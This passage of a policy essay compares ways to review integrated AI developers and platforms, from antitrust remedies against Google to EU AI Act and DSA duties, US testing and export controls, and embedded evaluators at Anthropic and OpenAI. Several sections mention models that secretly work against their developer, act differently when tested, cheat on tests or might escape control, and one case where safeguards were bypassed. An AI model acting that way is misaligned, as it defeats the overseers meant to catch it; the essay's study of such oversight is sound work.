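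Mehta refused to order the sales on 2 September 2025. He found that Google had not used Chrome or Android to break the law, and thought selling Chrome would be messy and risky. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google's older voice assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He included Gemini because he did not want Google to carry its dominance in search over into AI assistants. Google therefore cannot require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting the Play Store. But the order does not stop Google from putting Gemini into its own search engine, browser and operating system.

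A sale of Chrome might not have separated models from distribution. An OpenAI executive testified that the company would be interested in buying the browser, and the AI search company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for it. Either purchase would have given Chrome to another company with its own AI products. An order that separates a platform for safety reasons would have to exclude such buyers, leaving fewer companies able to pay.

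Mehta also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because browser makers and phone companies depend on the money. A trial witness revealed that Apple received 36% of Google's revenue from searches in Safari. In the invented example, a platform that received 36% of the developer's gain would get 1.8 and lose 2, so it would narrowly refuse the risky release. A split that allowed similar payments for AI models could leave the platform nearly as willing to approve a risky release as it was before.

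The payments are now a main issue on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

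Judges have refused break-ups in other cases too. In a decision made public in September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising technology but ordered the company to open it up to competitors. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law and let it keep its "competitive weapons". In November 2025 another judge had rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three government losses and no wins in such cases, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

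Even winning an antitrust case would not solve the safety problem. Courts must fit an antitrust remedy to the harm to competition, so a judge could not order a split just because a company reviews its models badly. Khan also considers an FTC rule, but it would rest on the agency's power over unfair competition. Splitting a company for safety reasons would almost certainly require a new law from Congress.

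### Costs, foreign rivals and new mergers

Dividing a company is expensive, and some of the costs last. Prices can rise because two companies may each add a profit margin where there used to be one. Khan concedes this, and also that a platform may invest less when it cannot enter neighbouring markets. Shareholders may do better than they expect, because they keep shares in both companies. *How to Regulate the Cloud* cites business experts who think Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company would be worth more if they were split up, partly because some customers dislike buying computing from a competitor.

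Financing the models is a bigger problem. Meta can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, which an independent model company would not have. Khan counts this kind of cross-financing as a reason to separate companies, since it gives the owner an advantage over rivals. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have lost billions of dollars a year. A new model company in that position might train fewer dangerous models, or it might rush them out and sell them to any platform that would pay.

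A split can also slow the withdrawal of a faulty model if the model company still runs it, because WhatsApp could then only switch the assistant off and wait for that company to act. ChatGPT would not have this problem if the law let developers keep their own chatbots.

Governments will worry about competition with other countries, since ByteDance and Alibaba would still own both models and platforms. An American law could cover every large platform that operates in the United States, including foreign ones, but American companies would still be at a disadvantage abroad, mainly because they would lose advertising money for research. An extra week of testing by a platform would matter less, because it delays a product's release without stopping the developer from working on its next model. Narechania and Sitaraman add that depending on a few companies is itself a security risk, because one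 failure could disrupt critical services.

Separated companies also tend to merge again, as the regional Bell companies did after 1996. Khan would review each separation every two or three years and end it once there were enough other routes to the market. For safety, that test suits dangers such as cyberattacks, since one platform's refusal to carry a model does little to prevent them when many other routes exist. But a refusal still protects the platform's own users, so the test does not suit dangers to them. A safety law should therefore let a large platform buy a model developer only if the buyer can show who else would review the model for those users.

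## Outside review of integrated companies by law and by contract

Splitting an AI company from its platform would probably take a new law and several years. Until then, outsiders can review the combined company. European law already requires some review, and the United States government tests some models before release if their developers agree. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Some of these reviewers learn far more about a model than an app store does, but few can stop its release.

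### Distributors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives each company in the supply chain a role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act defines a distributor as a party other than the provider or importer that makes the system available in the EU. The distributor's duties under Article 24 cover only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that controls a medical device.

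Before offering such a system, a distributor must check that it has the CE marking, which signals that the product meets EU rules, and that the right documents come with it. If the distributor has reason to believe, from information it already holds, that the system breaks the rules, it may not offer the system until someone has fixed it. If the system is already on sale, the distributor must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another responsible company does. If the system is dangerous, the distributor must also alert the authorities at once. A large company that neglects these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

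A separately owned marketplace will therefore have a legal duty to refuse some products, and it can't contract out of that duty. The duty will also help the marketplace defend itself if a rival complains that it refused a product for commercial reasons. But the check is shallow, because for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own product and attaches the marking itself, and the distributor doesn't have to run any tests.

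Nobody has the distributor's duty to check a product when its provider sells it directly. If Microsoft sells another company's recruitment software in its marketplace, Microsoft is the distributor and must check it. When Microsoft sells similar software that it developed itself, it is the provider and there is no distributor. It still has a provider's duties, which are heavier, but no other company has to confirm that it met them. A Microsoft subsidiary could sell the software and would count as a distributor, because the definition requires a separate legal person but not a separate owner, though it would then be checking its own parent company.

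The Article 24 duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU postponed these dates by sixteen and twelve months, respectively. Even without the delay, Article 24 would not have helped with Grok or Meta AI, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. The AI Office also supervises the systems a company builds on its own model, so an integrated company can't avoid its oversight by claiming a fault lies in the app.

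According to an explanatory recital in the AI Act, a company that builds its model into a very large platform should normally count as meeting the Act's risk duties if it meets those of the Digital Services Act. An integrated company may therefore be able to use one assessment of its own product for both laws.

### Launches under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its duties on the platform, regardless of who made the model, so they still apply when one company owns both. Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess its risks every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. Under Article 42 it must send its reports to the Commission and later publish them. The European Commission's Grok case is partly about the duty to assess risks before launch.

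A company doesn't have to wait for an answer before it launches. It also makes the first judgement about whether a function is likely to have a critical impact. An image editor that lets strangers alter people's photos should clearly qualify. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified, even if the law had covered ChatGPT, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle. An outside reviewer would be most useful for faults that a company doesn't foresee, but this rule is least likely to catch them.

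Outside auditors also examine each platform every year, at the platform's expense. They are more willing to criticise a paying client than the history of financial auditing might suggest. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The auditor was independent enough to fail its client, but failing an audit did not force Pornhub to change.

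In its report for 2026, X admits that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it treats the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere. X wrote this while the Commission was investigating images made by X's own chatbot. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports and audits measure compliance with the law and do not establish whether users are safe.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and it has fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million. It can order temporary measures in urgent cases and, as a last resort, have a court temporarily block the service. These powers can stop a harmful function, but in practice the Commission uses them after people have been exposed to it.

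On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot it had designated, by classing it as a very large online search engine. That category has much the same duties as a very large platform. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28.

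The designation matters because ChatGPT had no separate platform above it except the app stores. OpenAI will now have to assess risks to children, mental health, elections and public security, and the last of these could include help with cyberattacks. But the duty depends on the number of users, so a model that OpenAI sold only to a few hundred businesses through its API, or kept for its own staff, could be far more dangerous than ChatGPT and still fall outside the designation.

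### Testing by the United States government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to require a licence. Developers can submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically. Developers can also stop cooperating at any time.

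On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued a separate export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than its competitors.

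That company appears to have been Amazon. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report headlined "Amazon CEO's Talks With U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models." Amazon sells Anthropic's models and owns part of the company, so it stood to lose money from the directive. But it also competes with Anthropic and has invested in OpenAI, so outsiders can't be sure that safety was its only motive. Still, a separately owned distributor found a fault, and the model came off the market everywhere, which no single platform could have achieved by refusing to carry it. Someone who found the same fault inside an integrated company would most likely have reported it to a manager.

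The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July without explaining what had changed. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and received no such order, and asks whether Anthropic's quarrel with the defence department played a part. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a "voluntary" test. The government therefore has more power than the order suggests, but without a published standard nobody can tell whether it uses that power for safety. The FCC chairman's pressure on stations over Jimmy Kimmel raised the same doubt in broadcasting.

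### Mandatory vetting and rules for whole companies

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent review of every frontier model before release and to block any model that fails. Decisions would be reversible and would expire after a set time, and people who defend critical infrastructure would get models early. CAISI could conduct the reviews, with a budget of at least $100 million a year. Sexton concedes that a government agency may be slow, and that the White House could abuse the power to veto releases if it had it.

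The alternative is licensed private auditors, which recent bills call independent verification organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during training. A distribution platform cannot intervene that early, because it can refuse only what the developer offers it.

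The bill has two weaknesses as a replacement for a separate platform. First, nobody has to decide before each release whether the model should go out, so a release goes ahead unless an auditor raises an alarm. Second, the auditors would be paid by the companies they audit, the arrangement Partnoy blamed for the failures of financial gatekeepers. The Secretary's separate power to act does not help if the auditor never reports anything.

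Regulators also have to decide which companies the rules should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the large developer as a whole instead of particular models or uses. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that line, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Developers could also dispute how to count the computation, for example whether to include failed training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to cover using a measure such as yearly spending on AI research.

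That approach suits an integrated company well. A regulator of the whole company could look at the model, the app's standing instructions, its memory feature and the way staff approve updates, all of which contributed to the flattery problem in ChatGPT. It could also examine models the company uses only internally. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open, and their proposal targets new and severe dangers. Fake sexual images of children, which are already illegal, fall outside its main purpose. A spending threshold would also miss a platform that distributes other companies' models and trains none of its own.

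### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors have an employee's access but work for someone else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Distribution platforms have the same problem, since they usually see only the finished model.

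Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in such assessors. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), publishing some safety-relevant material would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are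 built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR published two reviews on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold at which Anthropic had promised to treat automated research as an early warning. Anthropic did not suppress this substantive disagreement, but it reached the public nearly four months after mid-July.

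The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have run under a separate agreement. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

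Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners have more authority, because a bank can't send them home and they report to an agency that can restrict its business. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees and it works from a research centre that houses some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

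Accenture, Anthropic's other large evaluator, has a more commercial interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's part alone would come each year to about thirteen times CAISI's annual budget. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers away from AI could hurt its main business.

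### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must prove it another way, before Apollo can publish it |
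| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Chooses its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

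Critics quickly pointed out that the agreements fell short of what was promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who raised a serious concern this way would be taking a risk. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

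The agreements do protect some unwelcome findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there directly. Transluce has no power to act itself, but the committee can hold up a release.

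Goodfire's position is weaker. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but the possibility of a future sale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Most of these assessments concern whether a model resists human control, a danger that distribution platforms hardly examine. They would do little about the harms that platforms notice most, such as sexual images of strangers or a chatbot that flirts with children. An assessor who spent four months looking for sabotage in OpenAI's training records could easily miss a bad setting in its image editor. These assessments therefore add to the review that separate platforms provide but do not replace it.

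The assessors also lack an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Good results on the usual tests may mean little if the company trained its model to do well on them. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare accounts with published rules, METR has to work out what the rules should be during its review. Other experts can't easily correct its judgement when the company has removed the evidence.

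### Who can stop a release

The table applies the three tests of an outside check to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can see | Can it stop a release? | What it loses if it misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act distributor, from December 2027 | The provider's documents | Yes, on its own service, but only for high-risk systems | A fine |
| Commission, under the AI Act | Documents, and the model if it chooses to test it | It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Public standing |
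| Commission, under the Digital Services Act | The platform's own risk reports | Not routinely; it can order urgent measures, usually after launch | Public standing |
| Digital Services Act auditor | The platform's compliance records | No | Reputation |
| Voluntary US testing | The model, up to 30 days before release | No | Public standing |
| US export controls | Whatever officials have learned | Yes | Public standing |
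| Mandatory US vetting (proposed) | The model and its safeguards | Yes | Public standing |
| FRONTIER Act auditor (proposed) | The developer's safety claims and procedures | Only by alerting the Secretary of Commerce, who can | Reputation, perhaps its licence |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No | Reputation |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, records and staff | No, though Transluce can go to a board committee that can | Reputation |

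The people who know a model best have no power over its release, and the officials who do have that power mostly depend on what others tell them. The Fable 5 directive shows the danger of this separation, because the government acted on a tip about one model without testing it against the others. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would connect the two groups, but only for imminent catastrophes. For lesser risks, Congress could let a serious written objection from an assessor automatically delay a release for two weeks while CAISI reviewed it.

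A delay would be much cheaper than a refusal when the assessor is wrong. Assessors could therefore afford to object on weaker evidence.

A developer could also promise such a delay by contract, without waiting for Congress. To answer Gyges's objection, the contract would have to stop the developer from ending it during a dispute, for example by requiring six months' public notice. The contract would still be weaker than a law, since the developer could break it and pay damages, just as Microsoft could ignore its joint board with OpenAI. But a public breach would warn customers and regulators before the model had spread far.

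None of the assessors loses money when a model they examined harms someone. Partnoy's remedy of making gatekeepers liable for a share of the damage could bankrupt a nonprofit like METR after one mistake, so few assessors would take the work. It is more realistic to make the developer fully liable and to judge assessors by publishing what they said before a release next to what happened afterwards. This requires dated reports on each major release, and the OpenAI agreements do not provide for reports that regular.

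Voluntary agreements also apply only to developers that choose to join. Neither scheme covers Grok or Meta AI, whose owners together have billions of users and approved the most notorious failures of 2025 and 2026. Requiring those companies to accept an assessor would probably take a law.
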